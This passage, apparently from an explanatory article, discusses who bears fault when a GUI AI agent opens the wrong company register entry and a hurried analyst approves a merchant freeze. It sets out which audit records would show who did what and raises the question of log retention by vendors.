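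The scapegoat argument has limits too, because an analyst who had ten minutes, the register page and the authority to refuse, but approved the freeze without looking, has done something wrong. If no reviewer could ever be at fault, operators would have little reason to expect care from any of them. To test whether the fault lies with the analyst or with how the work was organised, the operator can give the same file to ten other analysts under the same conditions. If eight of them also approve the freeze, the fault is mainly in how the operator organised the work. If all ten notice the wrong company number, the operator can fairly ask why this analyst did not.

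According to Freshfields, the Mills review similarly does not treat having a person in the process as a safeguard by itself, and it raises the question of whether reviewers have the information they need to challenge the AI system. Firms would have to decide what reviewers see and how they record a challenge. An operator that has never made those decisions has little basis for blaming a reviewer for the result.

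### Records that show who did what

None of this works unless someone can reconstruct the case. Freshfields quotes the Mills review's statement that "[a] useful answer is not enough if the basis for it cannot be reconstructed." In Pellwick's case, most of the questions about blame could be answered from five kinds of record.

| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Every page the agent saw, with the time and address | The register was correct, and the agent opened the wrong entry |
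| Every search, click and command | The agent searched by name although it had the company number |
| The versions of the model, the vendor's software and the instructions | Whether anyone changed the system after the operator tested it |
| The agent's own login | The agent, and not the analyst, opened the wrong page |
| What the analyst saw, for how long, and the reasons for approval | Whether the analyst could have noticed the mistake |

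The separate login is easy to overlook. A GUI agent uses the same screens as an employee, so it can work through the employee's account. If Pellwick's agent had used the analyst's account, the log would show the analyst opening the wrong company's entry and entering the finding, and the analyst would have no simple way to prove otherwise.

Screenshots matter because the register entry the operator sees a year later may differ from the one the agent read. Rerunning the agent is also unreliable, since it can give a different answer each time and the model developer may have retired that version.

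Asking the analyst for reasons helps only if giving them takes some thought. A box marked "reviewed" adds nothing to the eight-second approval. If the form had asked the analyst to copy the company numbers from the register page and the merchant's contract, the analyst would probably have noticed the mistake before the freeze. A simple program could make the same comparison, and an operator that left it to a hurried analyst would need to explain why.

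The operator may not hold all of these records. The vendor may keep the screenshots and the model developer the technical logs, and both have an interest in the outcome of a dispute. The operator should secure a right to copies before deploying the agent. A business in England generally has six years to sue for breach of contract, so a vendor that deletes its logs after 90 days could destroy evidence long before a claim begins.
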